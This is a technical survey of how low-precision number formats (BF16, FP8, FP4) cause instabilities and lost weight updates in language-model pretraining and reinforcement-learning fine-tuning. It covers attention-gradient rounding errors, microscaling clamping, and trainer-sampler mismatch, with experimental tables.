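Suppose both values lie between −4 and −2, where BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Their sum lies between −8 and −4, where the spacing is 1/32, so about half of these sums fall exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Ties-to-even would round some of them up and some down. But the values in the affected feature were mostly negative, so the smaller terms usually pushed the total just past the halfway point, and the total rounded away from zero.

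In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact total is −4.70399, just past the halfway point between two adjacent BF16 values (−4.703125), so BF16 rounds it to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the two large values add up to a representable number, rounding drops the small terms, which causes a much smaller error in the other direction, so the output is too negative on average. In the same features, dO was also mostly negative, so the product of dO and the error was positive and δ was too large.

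The fix relies on the fact that subtracting the same constant from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. If several scores tie for a positive maximum, the modified code subtracts two to eight times that maximum. If the tied maximum is negative, it subtracts nothing. In both cases, every weight before normalisation is below 1, and its products with the values have extra fraction bits whose rounding has no preferred direction. Subtracting the maximum plus a small fixed amount would not work, because the largest weights would then round the same way every time.

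With this change, GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps using either the AdamW or the Muon optimiser. A larger version was stable for 100,000 steps. The change has no effect in exact arithmetic, so its success is strong evidence that rounding caused the explosion.

### A second error in the attention gradient

Qiu and Yao's fix does not work in every setting. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, pretrained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with the newer FlashAttention-3. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. The gradient norm then grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 1.87, compared with 1.67 when attention ran in FP32. A run with Qiu and Yao's published code stalled within the first few billion tokens, because the code's larger subtraction made exponentials underflow.

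The main error again passed through δ but had a different source. FlashAttention-3 scales the scores and subtracts the maximum in one instruction with a single rounding, so the largest score does not become exactly zero. Subtracting the maximum before scaling stopped the blow-up. In a test on a saved copy of the model, giving the backward pass a correct output, still in BF16, also returned the gradient norm to normal, so rounding the final output was not the main problem in this model.

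The query gradients were still badly wrong. On inputs saved from the failing run, their median error after this repair was 219% of the true gradient's size. The remaining error arises when the program rounds dS to BF16, because its rows then no longer sum exactly to zero. If a row sums to ρ instead, the query gradient gains a false term

α ρ μ_k

where μ_k is the attention-weighted average key. The true gradient depends only on the differences between keys, so anything they have in common should cancel. In an example with four keys that share a first coordinate of 65,536, a rounding error of 3/1,024 in the row sum changes the first coordinate of the gradient from 0 to −24. The error also feeds on itself, since it drives the model towards larger keys, which make the false term larger.

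Chen and colleagues removed the term by making each row sum to zero again after rounding, much like the zero-sum projection that stops slingshots. The median query error fell to 0.34%, each training step took 4.7% longer, and the final loss matched that of FP32 attention. With only the first repair, training was stable but the final loss was about 0.014 higher, so a smooth loss curve does not rule out large gradient errors.

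### Shared scales in 8-bit training

FP8 training adds another source of error, because groups of values share a scale. Su, Kwun and colleagues (*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, 2025) trained nearly 1,000 language models of about 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 35 billion tokens. They compared BF16 with six-bit and eight-bit microscaling (MX) formats, the family that includes MXFP8. All the BF16 runs converged, but some runs that used MX formats in both the forward and backward passes diverged and never recovered. These were mostly runs of larger models trained for longer.

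One cause is in layer normalisation, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight. These weights often cluster just below 1. For a block with the weights 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904, the MX rule gives a scale of 2⁻⁹. Dividing by it produces numbers between 452 and 463. The largest E4M3 value is 448, so the program clamps all five to 448. Multiplying by the scale then turns each into 0.875, so the differences between them are lost.

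Clamping does not fully explain the divergence. In a small test network, leaving the layer-normalisation weights out of the 8-bit format delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Doubling the scale avoids the clamping, but it did not help either. The example suggests why. With only three fraction bits, the nearest available values at the larger scale are 0.875 and 0.9375, so all five weights still round to 0.875.

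Leaving activations and layer normalisation in BF16 kept the language models stable, as did using the MX format only in the forward pass. With E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, the final loss was within 0.002 of the BF16 baseline for models of 160 to 540 million parameters. The coarser E5M2 format raised the loss by up to 0.11 in the smaller models. Both changes reduce the speedup that FP8 is meant to provide.

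### Outliers and stochastic rounding in FP4

Shared scales are a bigger problem in FP4, where a single large activation can make the rest of its block round to zero. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that such outliers moved from one feature to another early in training but later settled in a few fixed ones.

Some outliers come from the network's design. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a token gets a near-zero weight only if its score is far below the others. Many feed-forward layers multiply two projections of the same input, which can make their output grow with the square of the input. Dong and colleagues corrected the rounding errors in the persistent outlier features and kept the most sensitive operations in higher precision. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, this reduced the loss gap with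 BF16 training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

NVFP4 limits the damage by using blocks of 16 values instead of the 32 in MXFP4, the microscaling version of FP4. It also stores each block's scale in FP8, so the scale need not be a power of two. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA combines the format with four techniques:

- **Layers in higher precision.** About 15% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network, stay in BF16, since training diverged without this exemption.
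- **Random Hadamard transforms.** Before computing weight gradients, the program multiplies both inputs by matching matrices that cancel out in the product. These spread an outlier over its neighbours. A block of 8, 0, 0 and 0, for example, can become 4, 4, 4 and 4.
- **Square blocks for weights.** The backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix. With 16 × 16 blocks, the weights round to the same values in both passes, so the gradient belongs to the function that the forward pass computed.
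- **Stochastic rounding of gradients.** The program chooses at random between the two nearest representable values.

If x lies between neighbouring values a and b, with a < b, stochastic rounding returns b with probability

(x − a) / (b − a)

and a otherwise. The average result is exactly x. In FP4, round-to-nearest always turns 0.1 into 0, while stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five. A small gradient that recurs over many steps therefore still moves the weights by the right amount on average.

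Stochastic rounding adds more noise than rounding to nearest, because an individual error can be almost as large as the full gap between the neighboring representable values a and b, instead of at most half of it. NVIDIA found stochastic rounding essential for gradients, where bias can build up, but harmful in the forward pass. When NVIDIA's engineers removed any one of the four techniques partway through training a 12-billion-parameter model, or kept fewer layers in BF16, the loss got worse.

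Researchers disagree on how much randomness helps. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model on AMD chips, hypothesizes that stochastic rounding brings little benefit in MXFP4 because it adds noise without dealing with outliers. Agrusa and colleagues replaced stochastic rounding with a less noisy unbiased method, which rotates the values randomly and then corrects the scale of each block. Together with a better choice of scales in the backward pass, this gave the largest single improvement in their comparison. Applying the unbiased method to tensors other than the gradients had no clear benefit.

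### How closely long FP4 runs match higher precision

NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in FP4 on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate fell. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The FP4 model did worse on programming, averaging 56.7% compared with 59.5%, though the developers thought this difference might be noise in the tests.

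Later runs have mostly had smaller gaps:

| Source | Format | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | slightly over 1.5% | FP8 |
| Same | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 1.5% | BF16 |
| Same | MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 2.5% | BF16 |
| Dong and colleagues | NVFP4 | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.58% | BF16 |
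| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | BF16 |
| Same | NVFP4 | 30 billion | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 | 550 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% | BF16 branches |

In the 8-billion-parameter comparison, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss. The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is less comparable with the others because its BF16 branches started from weights already trained in NVFP4, so it could leave out damage from earlier in the run.

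These results depend on keeping sensitive operations out of FP4. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports stable training for up to 25 trillion tokens. In one type of layer, up to 40% of the values rounded to zero in NVFP4, so the developers kept those layers in higher precision. The training recipe in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) uses FP8 instead of MXFP4 for the attention weights and values because FP8 was more stable. After 100 billion tokens, a model trained with this recipe had a validation loss of 2.395, which is 3.9% higher than the 2.305 reached in BF16. The use of NVFP4 in the surrounding projection layers may account for part of the gap.

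### Telling rounding failures from optimisation failures

A low-precision run can also explode for reasons unrelated to its number format. A high learning rate can destabilise training in FP32, and Adam can cause spikes without any rounding error. Su and colleagues separated these causes with paired runs of a small network. They trained it in FP32, then trained it again in an MX format from the same initial weights and on the same batches.

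All formats were stable at learning rates up to 10⁻⁴. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, two FP32 runs and six FP8 runs became unstable, and at 10⁻³ some runs failed in every format. The effect of rounding was therefore clearest at 5 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering the learning rate can prevent failures whether or not rounding caused them, so it is a poor way to identify the cause.

Another test is to raise the precision partway through a run. One network was stable in FP32 but diverged in MXFP8 at about step 5,090. Switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the divergence, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Rounding may still be the cause when a late switch fails, because the earlier errors may already have damaged the weights.

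Chen and colleagues froze their failing model and recomputed only the attention gradients of two layers in FP32. This isolates the effect of precision more cleanly than comparing separate training runs, whose weights drift apart. The forward pass and the loss stayed bit-for-bit identical, but the norm of the model's gradient fell by a factor of more than 100. Since only the arithmetic had changed, almost all of the original gradient was numerical error.

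Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice during training, and the developers could explain only the first failure. It came at about 8 trillion tokens, after they had switched the gradient sums for the output layer from FP32 to BF16 to speed up communication between chips. They were also training the model to predict tokens further ahead, but gave the loss for each of these extra predictions a weight of only 5%. The resulting small gradients were largely lost to rounding in BF16 addition, and one of the extra losses began to spike before the main loss did. Training stabilised when the developers returned to an earlier checkpoint and used FP32 sums again.

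The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching all tensors to BF16 did not stop it, but going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate early did. This suggests FP4 was not the immediate cause. However, the BF16 test started from the 16-trillion-token checkpoint, close to the failure, and activations in the early layers had been growing abnormally since about 7.5 trillion tokens, so the switch may have come too late to reverse damage from earlier rounding errors.

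## Weight updates that rounding erases

Rounding can also hold back learning without causing a spike or an explosion. If an update is too small for the weight's format, rounding erases it and the weight doesn't change. This problem is most common in fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks. Pretraining often uses learning rates around 10⁻⁴, while reinforcement learning on language models typically uses about 10⁻⁶.

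### Lost updates and delayed updates

Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, so an update must exceed half of that, 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, to change the stored value. An update of 10⁻⁶ is 61 times too small, and the sum rounds back to the old weight. If the program keeps only the BF16 weight, the next update starts from the same value and is lost too. A thousand such updates in one direction should add up to 0.001, but they leave the stored weight unchanged.

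FP32 master weights keep these updates, since FP32 values near 0.02 are only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart. The BF16 copy doesn't change until the master weight reaches the edge of its rounding interval. This takes about 61 updates in one direction if the master weight starts at the centre of the interval, as it does when training begins from a BF16 model. The BF16 copy then jumps by the full 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Master weights thus delay the effect of small updates that training purely in BF16 would lose permanently.

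In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) tested whether rounding erases small updates by applying twenty updates of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A BF16 weight of 0.02 did not change, while an FP32 master weight changed by 10⁻⁴, which was enough to change its BF16 copy.

Half the BF16 spacing is always between 1/512 and 1/256 of a weight's size, so larger weights need larger updates. Adam's steps, meanwhile, stay close to the learning rate η. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that, leaving aside weight decay, no step can exceed

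η √[(1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂)]

This is 10η for PyTorch's default settings and 1.4η for β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step changes only weights with magnitudes below about 256η, or 0.00077. In the five language models examined, 95 to 98% of the weights were larger than that.

### What changes in each reinforcement-learning step

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Usually, a *sampler* generates the answers from a BF16 copy of the model, and a separate *trainer* updates the FP32 master weights. After each step, the trainer rounds the new weights to BF16 and sends them to the sampler.

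Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, counted the weights that changed in a 30-billion-parameter model under five reinforcement-learning setups. In every setup, more than 99.4% of the FP32 weights changed per step, but only 0.6 to 0.7% of the BF16 weights did. In one setup, 2.43% of the weights changed in FP16, 0.61% in BF16 and 0.07% in FP8.

In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch between the sizes of weights and updates in an 8-billion-parameter model. About 95% of the weights were between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, while 83% of the one-step FP32 updates were between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Of the weights that changed in FP32, only 1.27% also changed in BF16.

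These figures are close to what we would expect from the spacing of BF16 values. For a weight of 0.02, a step of 10⁻⁶ covers 0.8% of the distance between adjacent BF16 values. Once the master weights have spread evenly across their rounding intervals, about 0.8% of such weights should cross into a neighboring interval at each step.

All three groups made these measurements to reduce network traffic. A trainer that sends only the changed BF16 values gives the sampler exactly the same weights as one that sends the whole model. Miahi and Belilovsky cut the data sent more than a hundredfold this way. The comparison is with ordinary BF16 practice, so it leaves open whether a model would learn better if the sampler received the small updates sooner.

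### How the delay affects learning

In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested this on language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Despite the title, rounding only delays the updates, because the trainer keeps them in its master weights. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 0.4 to 0.5% of the sampler's weights changed per step. Gao and Gao estimate that the sampler was 50 to 150 steps behind the trainer.

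Their most direct experiment used 64 logic puzzles about who is lying. One optimiser step raised the accuracy of an FP32 sampler from 17% to 84%, while a BF16 sampler stayed at 19% through three steps. The jump can be this large partly because Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate. If the weights start at BF16 values, rounding to BF16 hides nearly all of that movement.

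The usual software checks don't detect the delay. They compare the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give to the same tokens, but the trainer also rounds its weights to BF16 before computing those probabilities, so both lack the same updates. The log-probabilities differed by only about 0.01 per token in this comparison. The difference between log-probabilities computed with the master weights and with the sampler's copy grew to 0.10–0.16 on maths problems and about 0.45 on the logic puzzles.

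In Gao and Gao's fix, *Fair Cast*, the trainer stochastically rounds the weights it sends to the sampler, so an update of 10⁻⁶ to a weight of 0.02 changes the chance of rounding up by 0.8 percentage points. The trainer also computes the loss with the same rounded weights that the sampler used.

Both parts were necessary. Without the second part, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. The researchers also tried replacing random rounding with *error feedback*, which adds each weight's rounding error back to the weight before rounding it again.

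| Task | Parameters | Accuracy, round to nearest | Accuracy, Fair Cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 1.7 billion | 33% | 57% |
| Knights and knaves (logic), Muon optimiser | 1.7 billion | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.6 billion | 71.3% | 76.4% |
| MATH, levels 3–5 | 0.6 billion | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 1.7 billion | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| List functions | 1.7 billion | 66.8% | 52.3% |

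Across 25 matched pairs of runs, Fair Cast was ahead by more than one point in 18, within one point in six and behind in one. The average gain was 6.1 points, but much of it came from the zebra puzzles, where every run with ordinary rounding improved at first and then collapsed. Three of the four Fair Cast runs on these puzzles ended at 62 to 70%, close to the 69% reached with an FP32 sampler, but the fourth fell to 34% in its last fifteen steps. Many of the other gains are small enough to be noise, since a single comparison on a 512-problem test has a standard error of about 3 points.

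The delay was useful on list functions. Without it, the model soon stopped showing its working and gave only answers. Gao and Gao restored a delay of about 20 steps by sending the sampler a moving average of the master weights, and accuracy rose to 71%, higher than with ordinary rounding. They could not predict which tasks would benefit from the delay.

*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) provides separate evidence for the mechanism. At the same learning rate, models trained more slowly in BF16 than in FP16, and stochastic rounding of the master weights closed the gap. Raising the learning rate also closed it, but made the model's output probabilities diverge further from those of the reference model. Stochastic rounding also has a drawback, because rounding the same master weights twice produces two different models (*Draw Once*,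 2026).

### When the saved checkpoint is a different model

The delay can also distort evaluations. The master weights contain small updates that the sampler has never used to generate an answer, so the rewards don't reflect their effect. In one programming run, Gao and Gao found that the sampler's BF16 copy solved 59.8% of the test problems, while the FP32 master weights solved 9.1%. Five of the nine runs they checked had a gap of at least 12 points at some stage, and two still had one at the end.

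Converting the master weights to another format can therefore change the score. One set of saved weights solved 58.5% of the programming problems after conversion to BF16 but only 16.5% after conversion to FP16. FP16 preserved the untested updates that BF16 rounded away. With Fair Cast, the scores were 64.6% in BF16 and 62.2% in FP16. For models trained with ordinary BF16 training, Gao and Gao recommend evaluating the sampler's copy rather than the FP32 checkpoint.

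### Whether reinforcement learning changes only part of a network

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning updates only 5 to 30% of a model's parameters, across seven algorithms and ten models. They described this sparsity as intrinsic. Their figure covers whole training runs, so it is higher than the share of BF16 weights that change in a single step.

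Later work suggests that much of this sparsity comes from the number format. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Both papers cite work by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in which it also largely disappeared in FP32, though Zhu and colleagues report that task performance did not improve.

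The number of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the counting method. Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a fixed amount. BF16 values are closer together near zero, so this fixed tolerance can miss real changes in small weights. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its BF16 value was exactly the same before and after training.

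By this count, reinforcement learning still left far more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The share of unchanged weights was 36 to 92% in twelve models trained with reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% in three trained with supervised fine-tuning. When the same 14-billion-parameter base model was fine-tuned separately with each method, reinforcement learning left 68.3% of weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 18.8%.

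The format was the same throughout, so it cannot explain this difference by itself. The learning rate might explain part of it, because reinforcement learning usually uses a lower one. Most of the models were public releases that differed in training data and training length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

A longer run gives stronger evidence that rounding is not the whole explanation. After more than 3,000 training steps, over a third of one model's weights were unchanged. If the model had master weights and each weight had moved steadily in one direction by about 10⁻⁶ per step, most would have crossed a rounding boundary long before the end. The updates to the unchanged weights must have been much smaller or have largely cancelled out.

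Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to change the same weights in different runs. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the structure of the pretrained network. When they rotated or rearranged the weights of selected layers without changing what the network computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level.

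This experiment does not fully separate the effect of structure from the effect of rounding, because rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and small weights change more easily in BF16. The shared pattern could therefore come partly from the rounding threshold, which is the same for every run that starts from the same weights.

### Robot policies trained without master weights

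Some widely used robotics software permanently loses small weight updates to rounding. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in BF16 with no FP32 copy. Five of these train small added matrices at learning rates high enough for typical updates to survive rounding, but the other four train full weight matrices.

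It is easy to overlook that master weights are missing. The guides for two models in LeRobot, a popular robotics library, describe a BF16 setting as mixed precision, although it keeps no master weights. For another model, SmolVLA, Singh concluded from the code that the default was safe, but running it showed that 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights were in BF16.

Singh then trained SmolVLA and a larger model, π0.5, on simulated object-handling tasks, storing the weights either mostly in BF16, as LeRobot does, or in FP32. In the runs without an FP32 copy of the weights, every check found that at least 79% of the updates to BF16 weights had no effect.

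| Model | Learning rate | Success, LeRobot storage | Success, FP32 storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁴ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

In the tests behind the SmolVLA figures, the robot carried out 50 planned actions before looking again. When it replanned every 10 actions, the gap at the default learning rate shrank to 4.2 points (88.4% with LeRobot's storage and 92.6% with FP32).

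These failures were hard to predict from the training loss. For π0.5 at the lower learning rate, the version that almost always failed had a final loss of 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the version that usually succeeded.

The largest gaps come from models that had not finished learning, since even the FP32 versions scored well below their results at the default learning rate. Losing small updates has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Singh compared the two storage methods at equal rates and did not test whether BF16 storage could match FP32 storage if it used a higher rate.

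Yardımcı and Çoğurcu studied SmolVLA under reinforcement learning, also without master weights. After three training iterations, 96.02% of the weights in the main part of the network that generates actions were unchanged, bit for bit. They were mainly concerned with *task collapse*, in which the success rate on a task falls below half its starting level. If lost updates caused the collapse, adding master weights should have prevented it.

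One pilot added FP32 master weights and kept the learning rate the same. With a fixed amount of random exploration, the number of collapsed tasks rose from four of seven to all seven, and average success late in training fell from 31.6% to 8.6%. With a controller that adjusted the exploration, collapsed tasks rose from none to three, and average success fell from 58.5% to 28.3%. The model's success rate had started at 64.8%.

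The likely reason is that rounding had been limiting how far the weights moved. With master weights, the action-generating part of the network moved three to four times as far over the same number of iterations, at a learning rate taken from a BF16 recipe. The pilot had only one run per setting, and the two controller runs used different versions of the code, so the pilot does not show that FP32 is worse for this task. A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse, and Singh warns that a rate tuned for BF16 storage may be too high once small updates take effect.

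## Reinforcement learning with two programs that round differently

In reinforcement learning, the sampler that generates answers and the trainer that updates the weights are usually separate programs. Even with identical weights, they give slightly different probabilities to the same text. Researchers call this *training-inference mismatch*. As a result, the answers do not come from exactly the model that the trainer is updating, and many runs improve at first and then collapse.

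### Why the two programs disagree

The sampler generates answers one token at a time, using an engine built for speed, such as vLLM. The trainer already has the complete answer, so it processes all the tokens in parallel and then runs the backward pass. Each program has its own GPU routines, or *kernels*, which group operations and order sums differently. In BF16, these differences change how intermediate results round, and the rounding errors pass through dozens of layers before reaching the token probabilities.

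*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs on a sentence written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Most tokens had nearly the same probability in both. But after "The problem states", the sampler's most likely token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 56%. In a smaller model, the average difference was small, but the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by almost 1, which means their probabilities differed by a factor of almost 2.7.

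The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a small numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model selects.

### A biased gradient and a model trained for another program

Let π(y) be the probability that the trainer gives to an answer y, and μ(y) the probability that the sampler gives to it. Training tries to raise the expected reward, Σ π(y) R(y). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

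Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

This is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over answers drawn from π. But the answers come from the sampler, so the trainer actually estimates

Σ_y μ(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The two differ by Σ [μ(y) − π(y)] R(y) ∇log π(y). Generating more answers does not remove this bias.

Suppose an answer is a single token chosen from two options, and both earn a reward of 1. Neither option is better, so the average gradient should be zero. If the trainer gives each option 50% but the sampler gives them 52% and 48%, the average gradients for the two logits are 0.02 and −0.02. The update moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's. If both rewards were −1, it would move them away.

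*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) studies this effect, known as *drift*. Most algorithms subtract the average reward for each prompt, but that does not prevent drift partway through an answer, because the expected reward is above average when the text is heading towards a correct solution and below average after a mistake.

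The second consequence is what Qi and colleagues call the *deployment gap*. Training optimises the weights for the trainer's arithmetic, but users get answers from an inference program like the sampler. The weights that produce the highest reward in the trainer may not produce the highest reward in the inference program.

Zhong and colleagues found signs of this within the first ten steps of a run on school maths problems. An update should make the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely, but the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction. This didn't happen to any tokens when the two programs computed identical probabilities.

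### How small differences add up over a long answer

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the differences in log-probability add up. If they are 0.01 per token, the overall effect depends on whether their signs are random or all the same:

| Answer length in tokens | Typical ratio of the two probabilities, random signs | Ratio, same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
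| 1,000 | 1.4 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Real differences are partly random and partly in one direction. Because the sampler chose the tokens, it gives them slightly higher probabilities on average than the trainer does. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured an average log-probability difference of 0.00065 per token in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its answers averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the differences added up to about 3.7 per answer. The trainer therefore gave a typical answer about one-fortieth of the probability that the sampler gave it.

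Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, prove an upper bound on the gradient error that is proportional to the square of the answer's length. Each token adds error and makes the text that follows less representative of what the trainer would have generated. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. Tripling the length raises the bound ninefold, although the actual error may grow more slowly.

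### Importance weighting

The usual way to correct the gradient is importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's contribution by

ρ = π(y) / μ(y)

If the sampler is twice as likely as the trainer to produce an answer, that answer counts half as much. The average is then the correct gradient again. For long answers, however, ρ can be extremely large or small, so a few answers dominate the average and the gradient becomes noisy. Two variants limit the noise with a threshold C:

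- Truncated weighting uses C whenever ρ is larger than C.
- Masked weighting drops the answer whenever ρ is larger than C.

With C = 3, a ratio of 5 becomes 3 under truncation and 0 under masking. Both variants bring back some bias.

Feng Yao and colleagues applied a truncated weight to each token. This keeps the ratios moderate but corrects only the choice of the next token, not the probability of reaching the text before it. Jiacai Liu and colleagues instead proposed one masked weight for the whole answer, which has less bias but more noise.

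Common implementations of importance weighting need an extra forward pass, which is about a quarter of the trainer's computation if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Importance weighting also does not remove the deployment gap, because the corrected gradient still optimises the trainer's version of the model.

### Switching from BF16 to FP16

Qi and colleagues argued in October 2025 that BF16 was the root cause of the mismatch and that both programs should use FP16. FP16's rounding errors are eight times smaller than BF16's, and its narrower range matters less during reinforcement learning because pretraining has already settled the typical sizes of weights and activations. When they generated competition-maths answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and recomputed the probabilities in the trainer, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller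 in FP16 than in BF16.

They then designed a sanity test for training. From a standard collection of maths problems, they kept the 1,460 that the model solved in 20 to 80% of 40 attempts. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring training accuracy close to 100%. Most of the algorithms they tested were versions of GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average reward.

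| Algorithm | Format | Result in two software frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | Collapsed after peaking at 73% and 84% |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | Collapsed after peaking at 82% and 88% |
| GRPO with masked answer weights | BF16 | Stable but slow, reaching at most 95% |
| Simple policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | Stable, reaching 99% |

GSPO, an algorithm designed for mixture-of-experts models, lasted longer in BF16 than GRPO with token weights, but in one framework its gradients became NaN after 1,200 steps. On a separate maths competition, the best BF16 method scored 34% and the FP16 run scored 39%. The choice of algorithm made little difference in FP16.

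The advantage of FP16 also held in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a 14-billion-parameter dense model. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family became unstable in BF16 after about 150 steps but trained smoothly in FP16. Some of the faster learning may have another cause, because an FP16 sampler also receives small weight updates that a BF16 copy would round away.

Using a more precise format only for the sampler also helped. With a BF16 trainer and an FP32 sampler, training was fully stable, but generating answers took almost three times as long.

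### When the gap switches off useful gradients

Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI software, found that a more precise trainer can make learning worse. Their *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a test in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model earned more reward for shorter answers. The best strategy was to stop immediately, which the model should have learned within 100 steps. It did when both programs used BF16, but not when the trainer used FP32 and the sampler used BF16.

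The failure came from *clipping*, a safeguard that GRPO takes from an older algorithm called PPO. For each token, the trainer computes the ratio r of its current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. With A as the advantage, the trainer maximises

min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip limits r to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token from a good answer stops receiving a gradient once r rises above 1.2, and a token from a bad answer stops once r falls below 0.8. This prevents repeated updates from moving the model too far from the one that generated the answers.

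The rule assumes that r changes only when the model does. If the earlier probability comes from a sampler that uses a different format, then

log r = α + β

where α is the real change in the model and β is the gap between the two formats at the same weights. For a token with α = 0 and β = 0.25, r is 1.28. If the token belongs to a good answer, it gets no gradient, even though its probability has not changed. The engineers call this *phantom clipping*.

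At step 3, when the model had barely changed, clipping affected 13.5% of the tokens in the failing run and 1.0% in the run with matching formats. The engineers then changed one part of the failing setup at a time, always at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

| Trainer | Sampler | Change to the loss | Did the model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | None | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | None | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | None | Yes |
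| FP32 | BF16 | Fix r at 1 | Yes |
| FP32 | BF16 | Compute r with a separate BF16 pass | Yes |
| FP32 | BF16 | Raise ε from 0.2 to 10 | Yes |

In the last row, the clipping range was so wide that almost no tokens were clipped, and the model learned even though the gap was still present in r and in the gradients. A learning rate ten times higher also worked, presumably because the real changes were then larger than the gap.

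Phantom clipping requires a ratio r that compares probabilities from both programs. Many systems instead recompute the earlier probability in the trainer, so r starts at exactly 1. Some of those runs still collapse, so phantom clipping explains only some of the failures.

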